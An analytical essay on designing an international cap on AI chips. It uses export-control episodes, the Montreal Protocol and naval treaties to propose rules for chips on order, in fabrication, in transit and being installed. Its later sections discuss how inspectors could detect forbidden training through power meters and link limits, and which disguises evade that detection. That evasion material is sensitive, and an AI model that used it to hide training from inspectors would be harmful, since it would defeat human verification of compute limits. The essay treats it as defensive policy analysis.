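That summer the US government changed its mind and agreed to license H20 sales. Nvidia had the stock and had already written off its cost, so almost any sale would have been profitable. But the company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 (*NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*), around 1% of what it had sold in the ten weeks before the ban. Kress said large orders "never materialized" (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025), and blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China.

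Nvidia reported selling some of its H20 stock to a customer outside China for about $650 million in the quarter to July, although Kress had said in May that the chip had no market outside the country. She was mostly right, since these sales were small compared with the lost Chinese sales. But a company asking for relief has an incentive to describe its goods as unsellable, so officials should not take that claim on trust.

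### The H200, stopped by the buyer's government

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed but has more memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, officials would consider each application on its merits if the exporter met several conditions, some of which resemble the terms of a savings clause.

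Under the rule, a company may ship to China no more than half as many chips of a given model as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order, existing or new. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test, and Nvidia has to pay a 25% tariff on them when they do.

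The exports then stalled at almost every stage. The US government granted the first licences in February 2026, but by late April Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in (Nvidia, 2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences by July, though deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

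Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Kress, then the interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

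About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The stored chips have roughly the computing performance of 600,000 H100s, more than four times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

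It is unclear who owned the chips. If they had all been part of the $2.4 billion in sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, but an H200 sells for many times that. Nvidia therefore cannot have recorded most of them as sales in that quarter. They may have belonged to Nvidia, distributors or server makers, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high.

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the US government considered these chips to have already arrived, while the Chinese government considered them still in transit. This difference complicates a trade rule, but it would be a bigger problem for an agreement that counted the chips in each country on a certain date, because both governments could leave the same 600,000 chips out of their totals.

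### Chemical plants under construction in 1987

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and some related chemicals. According to the UK government's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), governments signed it on 16 September 1987 and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It froze production in industrialised countries at roughly the 1986 level and scheduled cuts to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50% in 1998.

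A CFC plant still under construction had produced nothing in 1986, so it added nothing to its country's baseline, and running it would have meant closing an older plant. Article 2(6) let a country add the new plant's production to its 1986 figure, subject to several conditions.

Builders had to have started the plant, or signed a contract for it, before the day of signature, and the country had to have provided for the plant in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The earlier date matters more, because a government that saw the treaty coming could have signed contracts through the summer of 1987, but by then it was too late to meet the deadline for legislation. The article does not specify whether the law had to name the plant or state its size.

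The country then had to finish the plant by 31 December 1990 and keep its consumption of the controlled chemicals, including the new output, to 0.5 kilograms per person a year. The consumption limit excluded the heaviest users, such as the United States, which were already well above it. A country that added production had to notify the treaty's secretariat. Developing countries with low consumption could not use the clause, but they had a more generous concession, a ten-year delay.

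Accounts of the negotiations generally attribute the clause to the Soviet Union, and its conditions closely fit the Soviet situation. The Soviet five-year plan had the force of law and ran from 1986 to the end of 1990, which was also the deadline for finishing plants. Few market economies would have had a law providing for a particular chemical plant. The negotiators had in effect written an exception for one country in general terms, whereas the naval treaty had named the *Mutsu*.

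It is unclear how much production the Soviet Union added, or whether any other country used the clause. With about 280 million people, the Soviet Union could consume at most 140,000 tonnes a year under the ceiling, weighted by how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. But the treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could produce more than the ceiling and still comply by exporting the extra. If the buyer was also a party to the treaty, the imports counted towards the buyer's own limit, so this loophole mattered mainly for sales to countries outside the treaty.

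The clause's best feature is that it raised the country's baseline instead of exempting the plant from the limits. An exempt plant could have kept running at full capacity as the limits tightened. Under the original schedule, a plant that could make 10,000 tonnes a year would have raised the country's allowance by 10,000 tonnes during the freeze, 8,000 from 1993 and 5,000 from 1998. Governments later tightened the treaty so that industrialised countries had to stop nearly all CFC production by 1996, which ended the extra allowance too.

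The article is less clear about how much production a country could add. It refers to "the production from such facilities", but a plant finished in 1990 had no production in 1986, and the text does not specify whether to use its planned capacity or its output in some later year. The two figures could differ a good deal, because a new plant often takes time to reach full capacity.

### The same four questions

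| | Chip shipments, October 2022 | H20, April 2025 | Computing services for Chinese companies, November 2026 | Montreal Protocol, Article 2(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as under way | Goods at the dock or moving on 7 October | Nothing | Services above the threshold before 19 November | Plants under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987 |
| Proof | Shipping records | None | A licence application | A law from before 1987, and notice to the secretariat |
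| Deadline | Export by 7 November 2022 | None, since the ban applied at once | Licence by 17 February 2027 | Completion by 31 December 1990 |
| Limit on quantity | None | No exports without a licence | None during the 90 days | Consumption of 0.5 kg per person a year |

The 2022 clause needed no limit on quantity because only so many chips can be on docks and lorries on one day. The Montreal negotiators had good reason to add a ceiling, because a country could have signed contracts for any number of chemical plants, and each plant can run for decades. A separate limit on the total matters more when an exemption relies more on promises, such as signed contracts, to show that work is under way.

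Contracts are also easier to fake than shipments. A buyer and a seller who both want an exemption can backdate an order without anyone else knowing. To backdate a shipment, they would also need false records from the carrier and the port. The Montreal clause accepted contracts, but it also required an earlier law, which was public and could not have been forged by a company. That requirement works only where governments plan production. Private chip orders have no equivalent, though a filing with a regulator or a large prepayment through a bank might serve the same purpose.

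Licences lead to a different kind of abuse, because the exporter has to persuade an official instead of meeting a fixed test. In 2022 the test was whether a chip was already on a ship, and lobbying a port official could not have changed that. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people familiar with the matter. Even if every approval was correct, companies and politicians had a reason to lobby him, and AsiaOne describes months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive before the policy changed.

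## Choosing a cutoff date and a rule for each stage of chip supply

The Montreal Protocol and most of the export rules set a date and a test for work already under way. A cap on AI chips would need both, but none of the main proposals for AI agreements contains them. The rules below are therefore suggestions based on the naval record and on drafts written for other purposes, and a negotiator could reasonably choose differently.

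### Four possible dates

A cutoff date fixes the holdings on which governments base each country's share and determines which unfinished chips their owners may complete. The date could fall before the plan is announced, on the day of the announcement, on the day governments sign, or on the day the agreement takes effect.

These dates could be far apart. In Washington, the talks took almost three months and ratification took another eighteen. The table assumes that a chip agreement takes as long and that the industry delivered 30 million H100-equivalents in the year before the announcement, which is the earlier estimate for 2026.

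| Cutoff date | Chips delivered after the announcement but before the cutoff, if output is constant (millions of H100-equivalents) | The same, if output doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the announcement | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| Announcement | 0 | 0 |
| Signature | 7.5 | 11 |
| Entry into force | 52.5 | 142 |

The negative numbers represent chips that companies had already received but that the early date would exclude. The earlier estimate implies that about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026. Setting the cutoff at entry into force could therefore allow more than three times the existing stock, even if companies didn't rush to buy.

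How buyers would rush to beat the limit depends on how much time they have. A wafer takes about ten months to become a running chip, so three months of talks would be too short to make many extra chips. Companies would instead empty their warehouses, pay for faster shipping and install racks quickly. If contracts counted, they would sign many more. With 21 months' warning, they could order new chips and have them running before the limit began.

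A date before the announcement removes most of this incentive, but it penalises companies that bought chips lawfully and relies on records that nobody knew they would need. If the cutoff is the date of signature, companies can read the final text before it affects them. The best argument for using the date of entry into force is that governments and companies have no legal duty before then. Scher and colleagues use that date in the only rule in their draft that treats older work differently, though the rule covers AI models rather than chips. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect would face a limit one-tenth of that for a new model. A company that expected the agreement could still train a very large model just before it took effect.

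A cutoff date favours the country with the most chips already running if it is early, and the country receiving chips fastest if it is late. The United States currently leads in both. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that attribute only about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. China would therefore probably want an early date, or shares based on something other than current holdings.

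The day of the announcement seems the best cutoff date because it's simple and leaves buyers little time to react. It would work less well than it did for Hughes, whose plan surprised everyone, because a cap on chips would follow months of public debate, when buyers could stock up. Negotiators could reduce this problem by comparing each company's declaration with the stock recorded in its accounts at the end of the previous quarter. A company that suddenly had far more chips would have to show where they came from.

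### Stopping work before ratification

Choosing an early cutoff date does not stop factories from making chips. The navies stopped work voluntarily in 1921 and 1922, and the halt lasted partly because every further month of building would have wasted their own governments' money. But chip companies would lose revenue by halting production, so they can't be expected to stop out of good faith. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion by November 2026, so eighteen months without sales would cost it almost $700 billion at that rate.

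Governments would have to order the halt. International law allows states to apply part of a treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider the rest, and the halt is the obvious part to apply first. Domestic law is a bigger obstacle. An American president can restrict chip exports within days, as the H20 ban showed, but would probably need authority from Congress to stop companies from installing their own chips in the United States.

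The case for a halt is still strong, because 142 million extra H100-equivalents would make almost any cap pointless. A halt would also make inspection easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. Each month without tracking adds to the number of chips they may have to search for.

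A halt should cover most packaging and new wafers for AI accelerators. It should let factories finish wafers already in process, because some steps have to follow one another within hours and stopping midway can ruin the wafer.

The halt should also expire after perhaps six months unless the parties renew it. Otherwise one parliament that is slow to ratify could keep the industry idle, as France kept the other naval powers waiting. An expiry date would make it easier for a reluctant government to leave, but the other governments would know when that might happen.

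No such halt is on the diplomatic agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two countries' new AI dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, avoid anything like an arms-control deal, and leave out export controls.

### What existing proposals would do with unfinished chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a rule for unfinished chips. Three of its articles would control chips from fabrication onwards, though it sets no national limits on them.

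Article V gives each country 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site. The country must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Article VI requires inspectors to follow new chips from the manufacture of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. A plant that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips. Under Article VII, owners must switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify.

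Article V sets a 120-day deadline for every cluster above the threshold, but according to an appendix, authorities will probably need up to two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The later draft made approval of each transfer more explicit and added a paragraph that lets the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the same approach, in which chip plants either accept monitoring or shut down.

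In effect, the draft lets the whole pipeline through under supervision. That is reasonable for an agreement that mainly controls what people do with chips, but it leaves several gaps for anyone who wants to turn it into a cap:

- The articles on chips contain no rule for open orders.
- If a plant has to stop because inspectors cannot track it, the draft does not specify what happens to its half-processed wafers.
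- A shipment already travelling when the agreement takes effect cannot have given 14 days' notice.
- The annual limit could apply to chips that factories start or to chips they finish.

It matters a great deal whether a limit applies to new wafers or finished chips. On the earlier estimates, about 26 million H100-equivalents would be in wafer processing or packaging at the end of 2026. Suppose a limit of 10 million a year began the next day. If it applied to finished chips, those 26 million would use up more than two and a half years of the allowance. If it applied to new wafers, they could all be finished without counting toward the limit.

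The notes on If Anyone Builds It also consider a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They reject it because new chips could do a lot of good under supervision. A ban would need a rule for half-made chips even more than a cap would, but the notes don't discuss such a rule.

None of the policies in Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue sets a rule for orders or unfinished chips. Six of the eight proposals they compared would track chip production, and seven would keep a register of where chips are. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes limiting the computing power that developers use for advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep the best chips out of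 countries where AI development might be unsafe.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the most abrupt rule of any of these texts. From the day the bill became law, work to build or upgrade an AI data centre could not "commence or proceed" until Congress had passed a set of laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it on 24 June, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has the same wording.

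Both bills count server racks as part of a data centre, so adding a rack would probably count as an upgrade. A company with half its racks connected on the cutoff date would not be allowed to connect the rest. The bills make no exception for work under way, and they do not stop factories from making more chips. They also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, with no exception for goods in transit.

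### A default for each stage

Under a cap, the owner of an unfinished chip can cancel it, finish it and count it towards the limit, finish it and leave it under an inspector's seal, or finish it only after retiring older chips of equal capacity. The table gives a recommended default for each stage.

| Stage on the cutoff date | Does it count towards the limit? | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
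| On order | No | Nothing, unless the buyer has room under its limit or retires older chips |
| In fabrication, with processor and memory still separate | No, but inspectors record the parts | Finish the parts and store them under seal |
| In packaging, with processor and memory already joined | Yes, in full, once finished | Finish and test it |
| In transit | Yes, in full | Deliver it, but keep it sealed until it is on the register |
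| Being installed | Yes, in full | Finish the work if there is room under the limit, and otherwise leave the chip switched off |

The dividing line is when packaging joins the processor to its memory. Nobody can use the parts as an accelerator before then. Once they are joined, separating them is impractical, and the factory will have a tested chip with a serial number within weeks. This rule does not depend on percentages of completion, which caused a lot of trouble over the *Mutsu* and the *West Virginia*.

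### Chips on order

Cancelling every unfilled order would be the simplest rule, but it would favour countries and companies that already have large stocks of chips. It would hurt newcomers and chip designers such as Nvidia that have promised to buy parts years ahead. The rule could instead let buyers complete their orders and count the chips against their limits. However, a buyer without room under its limit could not use the chips, and a limit high enough to fit every order would allow roughly three more years of production.

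A serious argument for making the chips and sealing them is that factories and skilled workers would stay in practice, unlike British shipyards during the building holiday. But somebody would have to pay for chips that lose value in storage, and the growing stock would tempt any government thinking of leaving the agreement.

Factories will still need some orders under a cap, because chips wear out. If 40 million H100-equivalents last three to six years, replacing them would take 7 to 13 million a year, less than half of what the industry delivers now. Fewer replacements would be needed at first, since most of the world's AI chips are fairly new.

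By default, therefore, an order should give the buyer no right to a chip. The supplier may fill the order only if the buyer has room under its limit or first retires older chips of the same total capacity. The drawback is that this still favours companies with many old chips to trade in. Orders placed before the cutoff should not get priority over later ones, because that would lead companies to sign contracts just to get a place in the queue.

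### Chips in fabrication

A country that fears a rival's breakout has good reason to want half-made chips destroyed. Wafers that have just entered the factory are also cheap to scrap, since most of the work on them is still to come. The argument for finishing the chips and counting them against the cap is that most of the money is already spent and the chips would be useful. That rule helps whichever country's companies have the most chips in production. Finishing chips only as older ones retire would suit companies with large fleets, but a factory can't hold a wafer halfway through production while a customer chooses which chips to retire.

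Sealing the parts separately is a better compromise. The factory finishes the processor dies, the memory company finishes its stacks, and both go into sealed storage. A packaging plant may join them when a buyer has room under the cap or retires older chips. The owner keeps something of value, and the decision can be reversed if the agreement fails. The owner also bears the cost of storage and ageing, so chip designers lose the most.

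Inspectors would have to calculate how many accelerators could be built from the stored parts before one type ran out. If each accelerator needs *d* dies and *h* memory stacks, then *D* dies and *H* stacks are enough for the smaller of *D*/*d* and *H*/*h* accelerators. For example, if each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks, 100,000 dies are enough for 50,000 accelerators and 480,000 stacks are enough for 60,000. Only 50,000 could be built, with 80,000 stacks left over.

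A country with a packaging plant could still seize the stored dies and memory and use them to exceed the cap quickly. Keeping the dies in Taiwan and the memory in South Korea, where factories already make most of them, would greatly reduce that risk.

Scher and colleagues give inspectors less help with chips that have not yet been assembled than with finished ones. They suggest recognising AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and by circuits specialised for AI arithmetic. A die still on the wafer has no such memory attached, so the agreement would need a list of chip designs to identify it. Their draft also forbids owners from salvaging parts from broken AI chips without permission, but it has no similar rule for new, unassembled parts, which are more dangerous because they work.

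### Chips in transit

The best reason to let a finished chip in transit arrive, and to count it toward the cap, is that it will exist somewhere whatever the governments decide. Cancelling the sale and sending the chip back would please the buyer's rivals but would punish the buyer for the shipment's timing. Making the buyer retire older chips first would leave the new ones waiting in ports and warehouses, where they could be taken. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips taken during transport become a greater danger as the number needed for a violation falls.

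The chip should travel to its destination in a sealed crate, since a seal costs little, and the buyer should open it only after the receiving country has entered the chip's serial number in the register. Within about a week, the seller should report every shipment that left before the cutoff, which would solve the problem of the 14 days' notice.

A chip should count toward the destination country's total from the moment it leaves the factory. Otherwise two governments could each leave it off their lists, which is the problem with the H200s in Hong Kong. This rule slightly favours exporting countries, because chips leave their totals early. The buyer's country also has to accept responsibility for chips it hasn't yet received. If that country refuses, the chips should go back to the seller under seal.

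### Chips being installed

Installation now takes only weeks, so a rack waiting for cables is nearly as good as one already running. A rule that counted only running chips would let a company fill a hall with racks, leave them unplugged to stay below its limit, and connect them all when it wanted to exceed that limit.

Stopping installation at once, as the American bills would, is a rule anyone can understand, and a photograph is good evidence of a violation. But it would leave expensive equipment idle even when the owner is well below its limit. It would also favour whoever had installed fastest, often because of better access to electricity.

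The 1922 treaty contains a precedent for a gentler rule. It let Britain finish changes to the armour of the battlecruiser *Renown* that had "already been commenced but temporarily suspended", according to the text in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The treaty otherwise banned such changes for Britain, the United States and Japan. Britain was keeping *Renown* anyway, so the exception did not increase the number of ships.

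Owners should likewise be free to finish installing chips that fit under the limit. If they don't all fit, the owner should choose which to leave off, and inspectors should check that they stay off, much as Article VII of the MIRI draft requires for chips whose use nobody can verify. An owner could then run its newest chips and switch off an equal capacity of old ones. This would again favour owners with many old chips, but it would save electricity. Under the draft's timetable, inspectors would visit every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, when they could also count the boxes in the loading bay.

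### Chips made in one country for another

The naval powers also had to deal with foreign orders, because their shipyards built for other navies. The treaty's limits on ship size applied to any ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. A chip agreement should copy this wording, since it covers the buyer, the maker and the place of manufacture.

Four further articles dealt with foreign ships, and they suit chips to varying degrees.

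| Article | Rule for warships | Use for chips |
|---|---|---|
| XV | A ship built for a country outside the treaty had to meet the size and gun limits for her type | Poor, because a buyer can connect thousands of small chips |
| XVI | The builder's government reported the dates of the contract and keel laying, and the ship's dimensions | Good, with the date the wafer started, the design and the buyer |
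| XVII | A country at war could not use ships that its yards were building for others or had not delivered | Good, as a ban on seizing foreign orders |
| XVIII | No party could give or sell a warship to a foreign navy | Poor, because a sale between parties only moves the chips from one total to another |

Article XVII barred a country at war from using warships it was building for another country. The delegates had a recent reason to want this rule, because in August 1914 Britain had taken over two battleships that its yards were completing for the Ottoman Empire. Like the ban on rebuilding condemned ships, the rule could not be suspended in wartime. Buyers of AI chips depend on even fewer factories than buyers of battleships did, so they would have good reason to insist on the same protection.

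For buyers outside the agreement, the draft by Scher and colleagues is a better model than Article XV. It presumes that sales of AI chips between parties will be approved and sales to anyone else refused. Under this rule, unfinished chips for a non-party should stay under seal until the buyer's country joins or the maker finds another customer.

Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent for the factories in Taiwan. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it, and admits international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

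Some chips have no named destination, because designers also build stock before they have customers for it. Counting these chips toward the designer's own country would give the United States a large total of chips that may end up elsewhere. Letting the designer name a buyer after the cutoff would be worse, since it could pick one in whichever country would gain most. These chips should count toward no country's total and stay sealed until a buyer with room under its limit takes them.

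### Chips owned in one country and housed in another

An American company's data centre in Malaysia could count towards either country's limit. The argument for counting by owner is that the American company decides who uses the chips, and can do so from anywhere. But only the host country can admit inspectors, cut off the electricity or seize the building, which is the argument for counting by location. Counting by owner would favour small host countries, which could have large data centres without using up their own limits, while counting by location would favour companies that can build abroad.

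Scher and colleagues' draft makes each country responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction but does not change who owns them. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, a large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Location is the better default because inspectors can check it. The register should still name the owner and main users, who also matter under the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, though in a different context. A company could avoid a limit based on location by moving its excess chips to a country with no limit, so chips in such a country should count for the owner's country.

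Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* makes a related criticism of the American moratorium. It argues that a halt in one country would move data centres to places with weaker rules, and that the United States would lose the leverage that comes with local ownership. An international cap would reduce this problem only if nearly all countries able to host large data centres joined.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. American negotiators would not want to reward smuggling by adding these chips to China's starting total. But if the chips counted against China's limit without raising its share, their owners would have a strong reason to hide them. It would be wiser to count them like any other chips for a short period, and to treat any that inspectors find later as violations.

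### An invented example

The two states below and their figures are invented. Each state has chips at every stage on the cutoff date. "Delivered" chips are at the data centre but not yet installed.

| Thousands of H100-equivalents | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1,000 | 300 |
| Delivered | 100 | 60 |
| In transit | 60 | 40 |
| In fabrication | 120 | 200 |
| On order | 400 | 300 |
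| Total | 1,680 | 900 |

A has more than three times as many installed chips as B, but B has more in the factories. Suppose they agree on a combined limit of 1.56 million chips, equal to all their finished chips, and divide it in proportion to their existing strength. Each side's share then depends on which chips count toward existing strength.

| What counts as existing strength | B's total as a share of A's | A's limit | B's limit |
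|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips only | 0.30 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Delivered chips and chips in transit as well | 0.34 | 1,160 | 400 |
| Chips in fabrication as well, at half weight | 0.41 | 1,107 | 453 |
| Everything, at full weight | 0.54 | 1,016 | 544 |

A would argue for counting only installed chips, because a country can use only the chips it has. Japan's naval experts made a similar argument about ships in 1921. B would reply that it has already paid for its chips in fabrication and would soon have narrowed the gap further. The United States made roughly the same argument about its ships. If everything counted, A would have to switch off 144,000 of its finished chips, while B could finish 144,000 more.

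Their positions would change if they were deciding what could be finished outside the limit. B would then want its chips in fabrication to count towards its share but not against its limit. In 1921, the United States got its unfinished warships counted towards its share, but they still counted against its limit.

Counting orders would be the worst choice for both. If B signed contracts for another 300 thousand chips just before the cutoff, the ratio of its total to A's would rise from 0.54 to 0.71, even though no extra chips had been made. A would have to order another 560 thousand to bring the ratio back to 0.54.

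B would also gain by stalling. Everything now in fabrication would be finished in about six months, and the ratio of B's finished chips to A's would by then have risen from 0.34 to 0.47, even if no factory started another wafer. A would want an early cutoff date for the same reason.

The recommended defaults would give B 0.34 and keep its 200 thousand chips in fabrication under seal as separate parts. B might refuse to sign for less than 0.41, which would raise its limit by 53 thousand chips. A should probably accept 0.41 if the alternative is a long argument. The two states' factories will finish 320 thousand chips over the six months, or about 53 thousand a month, so without a halt, another month of talks would add about as many chips as the two sides are disputing.

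## What to do with accelerators above the limit

Under one of the divisions in the invented example, State A would have to switch off 144,000 finished chips. Their owners could convert them to a permitted use, store them under seal, sell them to a buyer with room under its limit, or destroy them. Conversion is the most attractive choice because the chips keep earning money, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. No government has done any of this under an international agreement, so the times below are rough estimates.

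| Choice | Steps | Main cost | Time needed | Time to reverse | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Declare the site, change its software or network, install meters and cameras | Inspection, and the work the chips can no longer do | Weeks with existing equipment, one to three years with new secure hardware | Hours to weeks | Power use or data traffic that does not match the declared work |
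| Storage | Disconnect, record serial numbers, seal, guard | Loss of value | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | A broken seal, or a chip missing from a random count |
| Transfer | Find a buyer, notify inspectors, ship under seal, change both registers | A forced seller's discount | Weeks to months | Weeks to months, if the buyer agrees | No chip at the declared address |
| Destruction | Disable, record, shred, certify | All the remaining value | Months for a large stock | About ten months, to make new chips | Serial numbers without matching remains |

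### Two tests for a conversion

A conversion is reversible if the owner can go back to forbidden work. A reversible conversion is still safe enough if other countries would notice and act before the owner finished that work. This condition holds if *R* + *T* > *D* + *A*, where *R* is the time the owner needs to restore the chips, *T* is the length of the forbidden training run, *D* is the time inspectors need to detect the violation and *A* is the time governments need to respond.

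Suppose an owner can undo the conversion in two days and training takes 90 days, while detection takes a week and a response takes two months. The owner needs 92 days and governments need 67, so governments have 25 days to spare. Nearly all of the owner's time goes to the training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the longest sensible run today at about four and a half months, because a run started later on better hardware would overtake a longer one. As algorithms improve, a dangerous run will take less time and the margin will shrink.

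This test does not identify a permitted use that is dangerous in itself. No navy turned the *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Akagi* or *Kaga* back into a capital ship, but carriers became more important than capital ships. A drafter therefore also has to ask whether the permitted use is likely to become the more important capability.

### Facilities that run only approved models

The simplest conversion leaves the racks where they are and restricts what they may run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does this, letting owners keep running existing AI services under supervision. Inspectors would approve certain models, and the operator would declare each job.

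*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could check the declarations by repeating a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the operator lies about 1% of its jobs and inspectors repeat 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they would miss any job that the operator left out of its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the building, so that the operator would later have to account for it. The gateway is still only an outline design. Repeating jobs also requires access to code and models, which companies and governments guard closely.

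A power meter requires no such access. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and wrote software that tracks the rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

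Nobody has yet tried this on a real facility. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured real hardware in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, but only one Nvidia H200. From five seconds of its power use, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, and their detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. Fitting a probe to every GPU in a large facility would be impractical, but inspectors could probably fit them to a random sample.

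An operator could switch back to training within hours, but a training run would take weeks or months, and the meter would probably detect it within days. This conversion therefore does fairly well on the first test, provided governments respond quickly.

Restricting chips to a list of approved models is a weaker option. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that it is hard to show that a model can't do forbidden research, so inspectors would need to list the models they allow rather than those they forbid. They would then need proof of which model each chip was running, which is difficult to get with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is copy protection for digital media, which has a poor record.

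### Small clusters and slower links

A cap could instead let owners split surplus chips into clusters too small to train a leading model, but this is the worst of the options. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could connect such clusters over ordinary internet connections and train models above every threshold in current laws and proposals. Small clusters are also useful for research on their own. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Inspectors would also have to visit far more buildings. The draft on If Anyone Builds It sensibly forbids owners from breaking up clusters to escape monitoring.

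It makes more sense to keep the chips in one monitored building and slow the links between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Engineers could group chips into fixed pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else, or set an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or how much data they may exchange.

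*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 128 chips as a possible pod size and describes pods as one of the best options if governments need a measure soon. Technicians could fit slower network equipment to existing chips, and inspectors could watch the cables through cameras. To train a large model, an owner would have to rewire the building, and the cameras would show it.

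A sturdier version would enclose each chip or server in a tamper-proof box with a secure processor that controls its connections. Opening the box would destroy the chip. The same report estimates that such boxes would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and fit. Limits built into the chips would take longer to spread, because owners would have to replace their old chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a link limit that regulators could enforce in this way does not yet exist.

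Progress in distributed training makes any limit on link speed less effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats this as a serious challenge to the whole idea, and Rahman rates chip tracking well above caps on internet bandwidth. Slower links would still make cheating more expensive and give inspectors something visible to check. They are therefore worth adding to a power meter, but a drafter shouldn't rely on them alone. They would also restrict some permitted work, perhaps allowing AI services that handle text but not those that handle video.

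### Scientific computing

Surplus AI accelerators are often a poor fit for weather forecasts and physics simulations. Much of this work needs 64-bit numbers, on which an H100 is about fifteen times slower than on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Confining chips to 64-bit numbers could therefore be a safeguard, since an H100 restricted this way would be very slow at AI work. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's calculations. On existing hardware, though, the restriction would probably depend on software that the owner could replace.

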